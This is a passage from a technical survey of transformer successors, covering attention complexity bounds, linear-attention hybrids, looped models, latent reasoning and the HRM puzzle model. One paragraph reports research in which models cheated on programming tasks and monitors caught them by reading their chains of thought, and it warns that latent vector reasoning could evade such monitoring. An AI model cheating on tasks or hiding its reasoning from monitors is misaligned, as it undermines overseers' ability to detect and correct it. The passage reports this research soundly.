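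Samy Jelassi and colleagues gave this argument in *Repeat After Me* (2024) and proved that a two-layer transformer can copy texts whose length is exponential in its size. To choose the next token, the transformer takes the last few tokens it has written, finds where they occur in the original, and copies the token that follows. This method works because the transformer's store of keys and values grows with the text, but it can fail if the same few tokens occur twice.

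Random tokens are the worst case, and ordinary language is far more predictable. If a model predicts a text with an average loss of 2 nats per token, the text contains about 2.9 bits of information per token, and a million bits could in principle hold about 350,000 tokens. Few users want a model to reproduce a whole book exactly. The limit matters most when a text contains many arbitrary details, such as names or serial numbers, and the question comes after the text, because the model has to process the text without information about which details it will need. The limit doesn't apply to a recurrent model that can reread the text, or to a hybrid model with some ordinary attention layers.

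### How fast exact attention can be

Comparing every pair of tokens takes quadratic time. To argue that no other method can get the same result much faster, theorists link attention to a simpler problem called orthogonal vectors. The problem is to decide whether, among $n$ lists of zeros and ones, there are two with no 1 in the same place. The obvious method checks all pairs. According to the orthogonal vectors conjecture, no method is much faster, meaning that no algorithm takes time $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero once the lists are somewhat longer than $\log n$.

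A fast way to compute attention would solve this problem. The queries and keys can be chosen so that the score between a list $q$ and another list $k$ is $-4\ln n$ times the number of places where both have a 1. A pair with no such place scores 0 and contributes $e^0 = 1$, while any other pair contributes at most $n^{-4}$. These keys all have the value 1, and a dummy key with the value 0 and a score of $-2\ln n$ contributes $n^{-2}$. If $q$ has a partner, the output is at least $1/(1+n^{-2})$, which is almost 1. If it has none, the $n$ keys together contribute at most $n^{-3}$, so the output is at most $1/n$. One attention calculation therefore shows which lists have partners, so computing attention in time $n^{1.9}$ would refute the conjecture.

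This requires query and key entries only about as large as $\sqrt{\ln n}$. Josh Alman and Zhao Song proved in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (2023) that this size is a sharp threshold when vectors have about $\log n$ entries. Below it, an algorithm can approximate attention very closely in nearly linear time. At 100,000 tokens, $\sqrt{\ln n}$ is only about 3.4, although the theorem doesn't specify the constant factor.

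These bounds apply to methods that reproduce attention, which most proposed successors don't try to do. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (Alman and Hantao Yu, 2025) instead studies tasks, such as finding the most similar pair in a collection of documents. The opposite task, finding the least similar pair, is directly linked to the orthogonal vectors problem. If each document is represented as a list of zeros and ones that records which words it contains, two documents with no words in common are an orthogonal pair. If the conjecture holds, no architecture that runs in much less than quadratic time can reliably find the least similar pair in one pass, whatever it uses in place of attention.

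### What the refutations of 2026 changed

Theorists believed the orthogonal vectors conjecture partly because it follows from the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). SETH concerns satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values for $m$ variables that meet a list of conditions called clauses. According to SETH, if clauses can be long enough, no algorithm is much faster than trying all $2^m$ combinations.

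Ryan Williams's 2005 proof of the link splits the variables into two halves, each with $N = 2^{m/2}$ possible assignments. Each of these half-assignments gets a list with a 0 for every clause it satisfies and a 1 for every clause it doesn't. Two half-assignments together satisfy all the clauses exactly when their lists have no 1 in the same place. An algorithm that finds such a pair in time $N^{2-\varepsilon}$ would therefore solve satisfiability in about $2^{(1-\varepsilon/2)m}$ steps and refute SETH.

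On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This also disproves SETH, which is a stronger assumption. Fortnow and Gasarch called the refutation "this week's big news" on their blog, *Computational Complexity*. Williams, who had long doubted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, told AFP that he felt vindicated (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026). Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two people who had proposed it, expected almost no one outside the field to see immediate consequences.

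The gain in speed is tiny. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the new running time as $2^{O(m \log\log m/\sqrt{\log m})}$ for clauses of any fixed length. Ignoring the hidden constant, the exponent is still 97% of $m$ at a million variables, with base-2 logarithms.

Attention theorems that assume SETH and nothing weaker no longer establish their conclusions, because anything follows from a false assumption. The argument above is unaffected because it relies on the orthogonal vectors conjecture, not SETH. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) credits Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde with quadratic bounds for exact and approximate attention that also rest on this conjecture. The result for the document task still holds for the same reason.

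The conjecture is still open, but the evidence for it is weaker than before. The link from satisfiability runs in only one direction. Chukhin (2026) explains in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that nobody knows how to turn the new satisfiability algorithms into a fast method for orthogonal vectors. For lists of length $c\log n$, the best known algorithm takes time $n^{2-1/O(\log c)}$, a saving that shrinks as the lists get longer.

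A second source of support has gone. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) refutes its target with an algorithm found almost entirely by AI. The hypothesis, which concerns patterns in generalised networks, had implied that the orthogonal vectors problem with longer lists is hard. In the simplest case, the algorithm takes time $n^{3.99999}$, where exhaustive search takes $n^4$.

The version of the conjecture for longer lists still has some support. Williams's link also works for clauses of unlimited length, and Brunner and colleagues report that the corresponding hypothesis, which rules out a running time of $2^{(1-\varepsilon)m}$ for such clauses, is still open. Their proposed replacement for the Exponential Time Hypothesis is too weak to support the conjecture, because it excludes only algorithms far faster than $2^{m/2}$ and is consistent with a nearly linear method for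 orthogonal vectors.

Chukhin also proves, without relying on a conjecture, that circuits of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of layers need almost $n^2$ gates to solve orthogonal vectors, even if the lists are only a power of $\log n$ long. This gives limited support to the view that the problem is hard in general, because such circuits are bad at arithmetic and the algorithms that refuted the other hypotheses were all algebraic. An algebraic shortcut for orthogonal vectors would be hardly more surprising than the ones from October.

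If someone does find one, transformers may gain little. Huang and Chen have already beaten quadratic time for attention when the number of entries per query, $d$, is fixed. Their method takes roughly

$$n^{\,2-2/(\lfloor d/2\rfloor+1)}$$

steps, which is nearly linear for two or three entries and $n^{4/3}$ for four or five. With 64 entries, as in the original transformer, the exponent is 1.94. For a text of 100,000 tokens this would halve the work, before counting factors that the formula leaves out and that grow with $d$. A refutation of the conjecture could be just as modest in practice. Designers who want much cheaper layers will probably have to replace attention or approximate it, and accept that the layer does something slightly different.

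### What "new reasoning" could mean

Any digital neural network is a series of arithmetic operations that a general-purpose computer can run, so a successor to the transformer can't compute a function that such a computer can't. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in the 1990s that networks with infinitely precise numbers could in theory compute such functions, but no digital chip can store a number with infinite precision. A transformer can compute anything a general-purpose computer can if it may write as many steps as it needs and its memory and numerical precision can grow. Under those conditions, a successor couldn't compute any function that a transformer can't.

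A new architecture can still change how many steps an answer takes and how much computation each step needs. The savings can be very large, as with the looped model and the thousand swaps. If a problem would take a transformer a billion written tokens and a successor a few hundred loops, users would reasonably say the successor had a new ability. Current theory allows for differences of this size on particular tasks, but it doesn't show how often such tasks come up in useful work.

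An architecture may also make some computations easier to learn. A transformer can represent parity, which is whether a string of digits contains an odd number of 1s, since parity is in TC⁰. But Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin proved in *Why Are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) that when a transformer's output depends on every digit, as parity does, its parameters sit at isolated points, where small changes ruin the result. Training moves parameters in small steps and is unlikely to land on such a point. To compute parity, an LSTM only has to learn to flip one entry of its memory at each 1.

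Intermediate steps help with learning as well as with depth. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2025), Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki studied a version of the parity problem in which the model must also discover which digits count. They proved that training is slow if the model sees only final answers, but that a single parameter update can be enough if it also sees the correct intermediate results. But someone has to supply those results or reward the model for finding useful ones itself. An architecture that could learn long calculations from final answers alone would come closest to a new kind of reasoning, and no theorem about circuits or running time rules it out.

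## Experiments with replacements for attention

Theorems show what a layer could represent, but only training runs show whether a model learns better with it. In the best experiments of 2025 and 2026, researchers trained a new design and a transformer on the same text with about the same compute. Models that mix attention with recurrent layers usually did slightly better, with a gain about equal to that from using 1.5 to 2 times the training compute. Their savings in memory and time on very long texts were much larger.

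### How a linear attention layer updates its memory

An attention layer stores a key and a value for every token, whereas a linear attention layer keeps a single matrix $S$ of fixed size. The linear layer associates a key $k$ with a value $v$ by adding the product $v k^T$ to $S$, and it looks up a value by multiplying $S$ by a query. This returns the stored value if the query matches a key of length 1 and is orthogonal to every other stored key.

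Designs differ mainly in what they do with the old contents. Plain linear attention keeps everything, while Mamba-2, a state space model from 2024, fades the whole memory by a factor $\alpha_t$. Gated DeltaNet also erases whatever it had stored under the current key. Leaving out a factor that scales Mamba-2's new content, the three rules are

$$\text{linear attention:}\quad S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^T$$

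$$\text{Mamba-2:}\quad S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^T$$

$$\text{gated DeltaNet:}\quad S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^T\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^T$$

The network computes $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ from the current token. The new value completely replaces the old one when $\beta_t = 1$, and the layer writes nothing when $\beta_t = 0$.

Suppose a text reads "The apple costs 3. The pear costs 5. The apple now costs 4." Let the key for "apple" be (1, 0) and the key for "pear" (0, 1), and let each value be a single number, so that the memory is a pair of prices. With $\alpha$ = 0.9 and $\beta$ = 1 throughout, the memory changes like this:

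| After reading | Linear attention | Mamba-2 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple costs 3 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Pear costs 5 | (3, 5) | (2.7, 5) | (2.7, 5) |
| Apple now costs 4 | (7, 5) | (6.43, 4.5) | (4, 4.5) |

Only gated DeltaNet has the right price for the apple. Linear attention has added the apple's old and new prices together, and Mamba-2 could remove the old price only by decaying the pear's price as well. Gated DeltaNet's price for the pear has also decayed, to 4.5, but the layer can learn during training to keep $\alpha$ close to 1 when there is nothing to forget.

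Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives each column of the memory its own fading factor, so it could fade one price and keep the other. RWKV-7, a recurrent design from 2025, also has separate fading factors and can erase some entries more strongly than others.

The example also shows why a fixed-size memory has trouble with recall. A memory of two numbers has room for only two keys that don't overlap. If the next sentence gives the price of a plum as 10, its key has to overlap with the others, say (0.6, 0.8). Looking up the plum in (4, 4.5) gives 6, so gated DeltaNet adds the missing 4 along the plum's key, and with no fading the memory becomes (6.4, 7.7). Looking up the plum now gives the correct price, but looking up the apple gives 6.4 and the pear 7.7. Real layers have much more room, but the same problem arises once a text contains more separate facts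 than the memory has independent directions.

### Hybrid models and sparse attention

A hybrid model alternates recurrent and attention layers, most often three recurrent layers followed by one attention layer. The recurrent layers carry a running summary of the text, and the attention layers can still look up any earlier token exactly. Only the attention layers keep a growing store of keys and values, so in a 3:1 hybrid this store is about a quarter the size of a transformer's. Computation in the attention layers still grows with the square of the text's length, so on extremely long texts a 3:1 hybrid still needs at least about a quarter of a transformer's computation.

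Sparse attention keeps the queries, keys and values of ordinary attention but lets each token draw on only some of the earlier ones. In the simplest version, a sliding window, each token draws on only the most recent few hundred or few thousand. Other versions choose tokens by content, which requires predicting with little compute which ones will matter. Sparse attention can miss a fact if the token that holds it is outside the window or isn't chosen, though it doesn't blend facts together as a recurrent memory does. A model that chooses tokens by content usually has to store all of them in case it needs them later, so it saves more time than memory.

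### Recurrent models without attention

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* is the largest comparison of a purely recurrent design with the transformer. The xLSTM keeps the LSTM's gates but stores its memory in a matrix and can train in parallel. Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, and his colleagues trained 292 transformers and 380 xLSTMs, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, on the same web text. The xLSTMs reached a lower loss at every level of compute, over a range of more than four orders of magnitude.

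Much of this gain seems to come from layers that need less compute. At the best model size for each compute budget, the xLSTMs had more parameters than the transformers, but xLSTMs and transformers with the same number of parameters had similar losses. An xLSTM uses less compute for its memory than a transformer uses for attention, which leaves more for the rest of the network. The advantage therefore depends on the length of the training texts, which was 8,192 tokens in most runs. With longer texts, the best size for a transformer shrank considerably, while the best size for an xLSTM hardly changed.

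The xLSTM was also faster to run. With a prompt of about 16,000 tokens, it produced its first token in 30 to 50% less time than a transformer of the same size. After that, even the largest xLSTM generated each token faster than the smallest transformer.

The comparison probably favoured the xLSTM, because the transformers used the design of Llama 2, from 2023, and were trained with a recipe originally developed for the xLSTM. The researchers also measured only loss and speed, so a model that had trouble recalling details could still have scored well.

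In *Mamba-3*, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models with 1.5 billion parameters on standard language tasks. The best version of Mamba-3 scored an average of 2.2 percentage points higher than a transformer and 1.8 higher than gated DeltaNet. It matched Mamba-2's loss with half the memory. Mamba-3 can also rotate pairs of numbers in its memory by an angle that depends on the token. To track whether a lamp with one button is on, for example, it can rotate a pair by 180 degrees at each press, whereas Mamba-2 can only shrink the numbers in its memory, not reverse their sign. Mamba-3 solved arithmetic exercises of this type almost perfectly, while Mamba-2 did no better than guessing.

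Recall is still the main weakness of recurrent models. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), reports a test in which small models were given a list of zeros and ones and had to return the entry at a given position. A pure gated DeltaNet model answered correctly 83% of the time with 64 entries and 68% with 128, where guessing would give 50%. A transformer was nearly perfect, and a hybrid made no mistakes. The paper also cites evidence that poor recall explains most of the gap in loss between earlier linear recurrent models and transformers. Most developers who want recurrent layers in a large model therefore keep some attention.

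### Hybrids at equal compute

In 2024, researchers at Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention, one of the first at that size. A newer experiment at Ai2 is more informative because it used a stronger recurrent layer and its training code and logs are public. Merrill and colleagues replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter transformer, with gated DeltaNet. They trained the hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens and kept nearly all other settings the same.

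The hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text after 35% fewer tokens, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, after 49% fewer. Since the two models train at about the same speed, these savings are equivalent to 1.5 and two times the compute. The results on other tests were less even:

| Test | Olmo 3, after pre-training | Hybrid, after pre-training | Olmo 3, after further training | Hybrid, after further training |
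|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General questions | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

The scores after pre-training are the fairer comparison because Ai2 changed the setup for the hybrid's further training, using a slightly different selection of data and doubling the batch size. These changes may explain why the hybrid then caught up in code and general questions.

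Ai2 replaced the three quarters of Olmo 3's layers that use a sliding window of 4,096 tokens, so the experiment compares gated DeltaNet with a sliding window, not with ordinary attention. This partly explains the hybrid's results on RULER, a set of tests of finding information in long texts. When Ai2 extended both models to long texts by the same method, the hybrid scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. A different method raised the hybrid's score to 85.0. At 4,000 tokens, where a sliding window still covers the whole text, Olmo 3 led by 95.8 to 92.8.

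At 32,000 tokens, a single attention layer with Olmo 3's dimensions and a common space-saving technique uses 128 mebibytes of memory, while a sliding-window layer uses 16 and a gated DeltaNet layer uses about 1.

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a hybrid model from Moonshot with three KDA layers for every attention layer and 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. It beat a model with attention in every layer, trained in the same way, on every task Moonshot tried. It also needed up to 75% less memory for keys and values, and at a million tokens it generated text up to six times as fast. The speed comes partly from the memory savings, which let a chip serve more users at once.

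The gain in quality is much smaller than the gain in speed. In a test with smaller models and equal compute, *Kimi Linear* gives a held-out perplexity of 5.65 for the 3:1 hybrid and 5.77 for attention alone, a difference in loss of 0.02. With fifteen KDA layers for every attention layer, perplexity was 5.82. So some attention is useful, but most attention layers can apparently be replaced.

### Whether the advantage grows with scale

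Merrill and colleagues tested this by training transformers, pure gated DeltaNet models and hybrids at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with five amounts of data for each size. They fitted the formula

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and α and β are now scaling exponents. The exponents were 0.252 and 0.213 for the transformer and 0.226 and 0.219 for the hybrid, which is too close to tell apart statistically. When the researchers set every exponent to 0.22, the only clear difference was in $B$, which was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. If nothing else differs, the hybrid reaches the same loss with

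$$\left(\frac{94.9}{83.7}\right)^{1/0.22} \approx 1.8$$

times less data, or 1.8 times less compute, at any scale.

The same researchers project that the saving in data will rise from about 1.3-fold at 1 billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion. That projection relies on small differences between the exponents, which the data can't confirm, and it is extrapolated beyond 1 billion parameters. At 10²² FLOP they predict that the hybrid's loss will be 0.04 lower, but the 95% interval runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher. On a set of easy tests, the hybrid's lead in bits per byte, a measure similar to loss, fell from 0.030 at 760 million parameters to 0.013 at 1 billion. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but they don't support a growing advantage.

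### Better tracking, similar language models

Ai2 also tested whether the models track state as theory predicts. Merrill and colleagues trained small models on programs that repeatedly swap the values of five variables, then asked them for the final value of one variable. When the transformer did not write out any steps, its accuracy dropped quickly as the programs got longer. Gated DeltaNet and the hybrid stayed almost perfect up to 128 updates, as long as $\beta_t$ was allowed to reach 2. With the usual limit of 1, gated DeltaNet got 22% right at 128 updates, compared with 20% for guessing.

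A harder test combined tracking with recall. The models had to follow swaps among several pointers and then look up the list entry that one of them pointed to. Only the hybrid with the wider range of $\beta_t$ could do this reliably. With the usual limit on $\beta_t$, the hybrid got 57% right at the longest length, against 50% for guessing.

Two experiments suggest that better tracking explains little of hybrids' advantage in predicting ordinary text. Merrill and colleagues offer a theory of how it could help, in which a language model learns a huge number of separate skills and needs less data for those its architecture can represent. In this theory, a more expressive architecture reduces the data needed by a constant factor but doesn't change the exponent. But when they restricted $\beta_t$ in their language models, which should have removed much of the tracking ability, the models scaled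 almost as well as before. In *Complex KDA*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) extended KDA so that one layer could track more complicated changes, then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The extended version and ordinary KDA beat a transformer by about the same margin.

The more likely explanation is that these layers summarise recent text effectively with little compute, and that difficult tracking problems are rare in ordinary training data. Better tracking could still matter for work such as following a long computer program, but the benefit would hardly show in average loss.

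### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, built a large hybrid called MiniMax-Text-01 but used attention in every layer of its next major design, M2, in October 2025. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pre-training, wrote in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the hybrid looked as good as full attention on the usual tests but, at a larger scale, had clear deficits in "complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks", where an answer depends on connecting several facts. MiniMax designed extra tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it passed them, but Sun couldn't be sure that those tests would predict performance in still larger models.

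The hybrid also had practical problems. Sun wrote that linear attention was more sensitive to rounding errors and that its software was immature. It also didn't work well with prefix caching, in which a server reuses its calculations for text it has already processed. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, points out that prefix caching is especially valuable for coding agents because they often reread the same files. He regards most of these problems as implementation issues rather than limits of the designs themselves.

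MiniMax's objection to linear attention is hard to evaluate because the company hasn't published scores for the reasoning deficits. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) instead gives results for a hybrid with sliding windows:

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Extracting common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
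| Extracting common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation into English from a language learned in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |

On this evidence, a developer who tested only general knowledge and mathematics would have seen no loss in performance. After further training, the sliding-window model also did worse on several long agent tasks, though it did better on a few others.

MiniMax had converted a partly trained model to sliding windows instead of training one from the start. Sun thinks this was part of the trouble, because the attention patterns that retrieve distant information form early and are hard to change later. The phone maker Xiaomi had better results. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a hybrid that used windows of only 128 tokens and beat full attention on difficult reasoning tests. Without an extra adjustable term that lets a token give little weight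 to everything in its window, the hybrid did noticeably worse on general tests. MiniMax had tried a related fix, and Sun doubts that it would have solved the problem.

The linear layers in MiniMax's earlier hybrid were also weaker than the ones Moonshot and Ai2 later used. They used Lightning Attention. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) explains that this method fades the memory at a fixed rate and can't erase an outdated value. Ai2's tests suggest that the ability to erase matters. A hybrid with Mamba-2 layers, which also can't erase single values, fell behind the transformer at 1 billion parameters, while the gated DeltaNet hybrid stayed ahead. MiniMax's experience is good evidence that standard tests can miss a loss of ability, but its weaker layers make it much weaker evidence against newer hybrids.

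MiniMax kept looking for a more efficient form of attention. In May 2026 it previewed sparse attention for its next model, M3. According to company figures quoted in *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026), at a million tokens the model reads a prompt 9.7 times as fast and generates text 15.6 times as fast.

### Subquadratic and its 64-fold saving

The start-up Subquadratic made a much bigger claim in June 2026. The compute needed for its sparse attention is supposed to grow only in proportion to the length of the text. Subquadratic's *SubQ 1.1 Small Technical Report* reports that this method uses 64.5 times less compute than ordinary attention at a million tokens, and that a single attention layer runs 56 times as fast as with FlashAttention-2, a widely used program for computing attention.

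A layer that runs 56 times as fast doesn't make the whole model 56 times as fast, because the other layers take as long as before. If attention accounts for a share $p$ of the running time, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/56}$$

which is about twofold if attention takes half the time and 8.6-fold if it takes 90%. Attention's share is high at a million tokens but low on short prompts, where there is little to gain. FlashAttention-2 also dates from 2023, so a fair test of speed would use the fastest current program on the same chip.

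Subquadratic hired Appen, a company that supplies and evaluates AI data, to test its models. Appen's *Benchmarking Subquadratic's latest model and SSA Kernel* found 62.8 times fewer operations at a million tokens, close to Subquadratic's own figure, and found that computation roughly doubled when the text length doubled. These results reasonably support the claim about how much computation attention requires. Appen also measured a success rate of 81.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and its *Technical Benchmark Brief* concludes that sparse attention does not reduce quality on complex reasoning.

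That conclusion goes too far. Appen could send prompts to the model but had no access to its weights, so it could confirm how well the model answered but not why. Subquadratic has also disclosed that it built SubQ 1.1 Small from an existing model with published weights, replacing the attention layers and training the result further on longer and longer texts, up to 2 million tokens. TechDefused's *Subquadratic claims to have solved the efficiency problem in large language models* identifies the original as one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Much of SubQ's ability to fix bugs could have come from that model, which learned with its original attention layers.

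Subquadratic could separate the effects by giving the original model the same further training without replacing its attention, then comparing the two models on short texts and on long ones that require connecting several facts. Finding one odd sentence in a long document, a popular test that Appen also used, is too easy for this purpose. Even a good result would only show that sparse attention preserves abilities with less computation. To show that it also makes training more efficient, the company would have to train both designs from the beginning.

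### How these gains compare with the transformer's

A hybrid that cuts training compute by a factor of 1.3 to two is at most a small leap. At the earlier growth rate of 4.1-fold a year, the saving equals two to six months of growth in compute. On Gundlach and colleagues' curves, the loss of an LSTM and that of a transformer differ by 0.55 at 10²² FLOP. That is more than ten times the difference of 0.04 that Ai2 predicts between a transformer and a hybrid, although the two comparisons used different training texts.

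The experiments provide fairly strong evidence that these hybrids don't have a scaling advantage like the transformer's. Ai2's 7-billion-parameter hybrid took about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. At that scale, a successor that matched the transformer at 10¹⁸ FLOP and improved the exponent as much as the transformer did would have needed about one-thirtieth of Olmo 3's compute. The hybrid's measured saving was between 1.5-fold and twofold. A slightly better exponent is still possible, and a few experiments at that size would be enough to detect one.

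Whether hybrids bring new abilities is harder to judge. They can follow long series of swaps in one pass, and in small tests they can use the result to look something up, while transformers of similar size fail at both. This is a real difference in what the models learn, but so far researchers have shown it only in short artificial programs, where a transformer could also write out its steps. On very long documents, a sixfold increase in speed may make some jobs affordable for the first time, which users would notice more than a small drop in loss.

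## Experiments with models built to reason differently

Hybrids use less memory and run faster, but like transformers, they still produce an answer one token at a time. Other designs change how a model reaches its answer. Looped networks run the same layers many times, some models carry out intermediate steps in vectors instead of words, and others revise a whole answer at once. Several of these models have achieved striking scores with very few parameters. Such a score can come from the architecture, the training procedure, or training data that closely resembled the test. Identifying the source requires changing one of these while keeping the others fixed, and few of the models have been compared this way. In the comparisons that exist, training and data explain most of the results. The main exception is that looped networks do much better than ordinary ones on puzzles such as Sudoku when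 neither can write out its steps.

### Looped language models

A looped transformer reuses its layers to gain depth without extra parameters. Jonas Geiping and colleagues described an early large one, Huginn, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens. Two layers process the text, a block of four layers runs in a loop, and two more layers turn the result into a prediction. The number of loops varied randomly during training, averaging about 32, so that users could later choose how many to run. With 32 loops, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

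Extra loops improved Huginn's answers to reasoning questions. An early version also solved about five times as many school mathematics problems as an ordinary model with a similar number of parameters and the same training text, but the looped model used far more computation. *Solve the Loop* (2026) cites Geiping and colleagues' estimate that training such a model can take as many operations as training an ordinary one ten times larger. A survey, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), calls Huginn competitive with ordinary models that have tens of billions of parameters. This overstates its performance. Geiping and colleagues' figure of 50 billion parameters referred to the computation Huginn used with many loops. In their tests, Huginn performed about as well as a 7-billion-parameter model from early 2024.

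Ouro, a later family of looped models, has up to 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Its developers report that it matches ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters. Ouro runs its layers four times, so its largest version does about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 10 billion parameters. The reported performance is therefore close to what we would expect from the computation alone.

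Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, compared the designs at equal compute. They trained 116 models with one, two, four or eight loops. Every model passed each token through 20 layers in total, so the more loops a model had, the fewer different layers it contained. They then fitted a scaling law of the same form as Merrill and colleagues' for hybrids, but replaced the number of parameters with an effective number

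$$n_{\text{eff}} = n_1 + r^{\varphi}\, n_2$$

where $n_1$ is the number of parameters outside the loop, $n_2$ the number inside it and $r$ the number of loops. If φ were 1, running a layer again would be as useful as adding a new one. If it were 0, running it again would be useless.

Schwethelm and colleagues found φ = 0.46, which makes a layer that runs four times worth about $4^{0.46}$, or 1.9, layers that run once. The version with four loops has four layers that run once and four that run four times. The looped layers are worth about 7.6 ordinary ones, so the whole model performs as if it had 11.6 layers but uses as much compute as one with 20. In their own example, a looped model with 410 million parameters matched an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion.

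At equal compute, four loops raised the loss by 0.05 to 0.08. The gap was still 0.06 in a run with about 20 times the compute of the largest in the main series. For ordinary text prediction, this gap is larger than the 0.04 reduction in loss that Ai2 predicted from switching to a hybrid. A better connection between loops raised φ to 0.65, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

However, average loss may be the wrong test for these models. Schwethelm and colleagues cite comparisons at equal compute in which looped models had less factual knowledge than ordinary models but matched or beat them on reasoning tests. This is plausible because a network has to store facts in its parameters, while a long calculation mainly needs depth. But *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes the benefit users get from adding loops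 as unreliable, especially in Ouro. Developers may be able to avoid some of the training cost by turning an already trained ordinary model into a looped one, and *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) lists several methods for doing so.

### Intermediate steps without words

In a chain of thought, the model converts its final vector into a token, then uses that token as input for the next step. This loses most of the vector's contents. A token holds fewer than 20 bits of information, while a vector of 768 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 12,288 bits. Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), feeds the vector straight back into the network. In principle, one vector can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written step usually commits the model to one.

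Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on written reasoning steps, then replaced the steps with vectors in stages. In a control experiment, they used the same staged training but with filler tokens in place of the vectors.

| Method | School mathematics (%) | Logic puzzles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Written steps | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Vectors (Coconut) | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Filler tokens, same staged training | 24.1 | 96.6 |

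On the logic puzzles, the staged training produced almost all of the gain, since filler tokens did nearly as well as vectors. On mathematics, the vectors helped, but written steps helped more. A later method keeps the tokens but gives the model a private vocabulary for its steps. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method performed nearly as well as ordinary written reasoning while using up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens.

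Latent reasoning worries researchers who look for misbehaviour by reading what models write before they answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that a second model caught cheating on programming tasks far more often when it could read the first model's chain of thought than when it saw only the actions and answers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that latent reasoning could end this oversight, because a model that can do long calculations in vectors doesn't need to write them down. Written reasoning can also mislead, since it sometimes omits what influenced the model, but researchers have no equally convenient way to read vectors.

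### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Much of the evidence for new kinds of reasoning comes from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that François Chollet started in 2019. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule, which is different for every puzzle, and apply it to a new grid, usually with two attempts allowed.

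In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has only 27 million parameters and scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1. Sapient said the brain inspired the design. A slow module handles planning and a fast module handles details, and the two exchange vectors several times before the network produces an answer. An outer loop feeds the result back in up to 16 times, and a learned signal determines when to stop.

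The foundation that runs the tests checked the model and took it apart. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports 32% on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The first score is impressive for such a small model, and the second is close to nothing. The foundation's researchers then changed one part at a time:

| Change | Effect on the ARC-AGI-1 score |
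|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer of the same size in place of the two modules | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Two outer loops instead of one | 13 points higher |
| Eight outer loops instead of one | About double |
| Training only on the examples from the test puzzles | 31% instead of 41% |
| At most 30 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Within 4% of the maximum |

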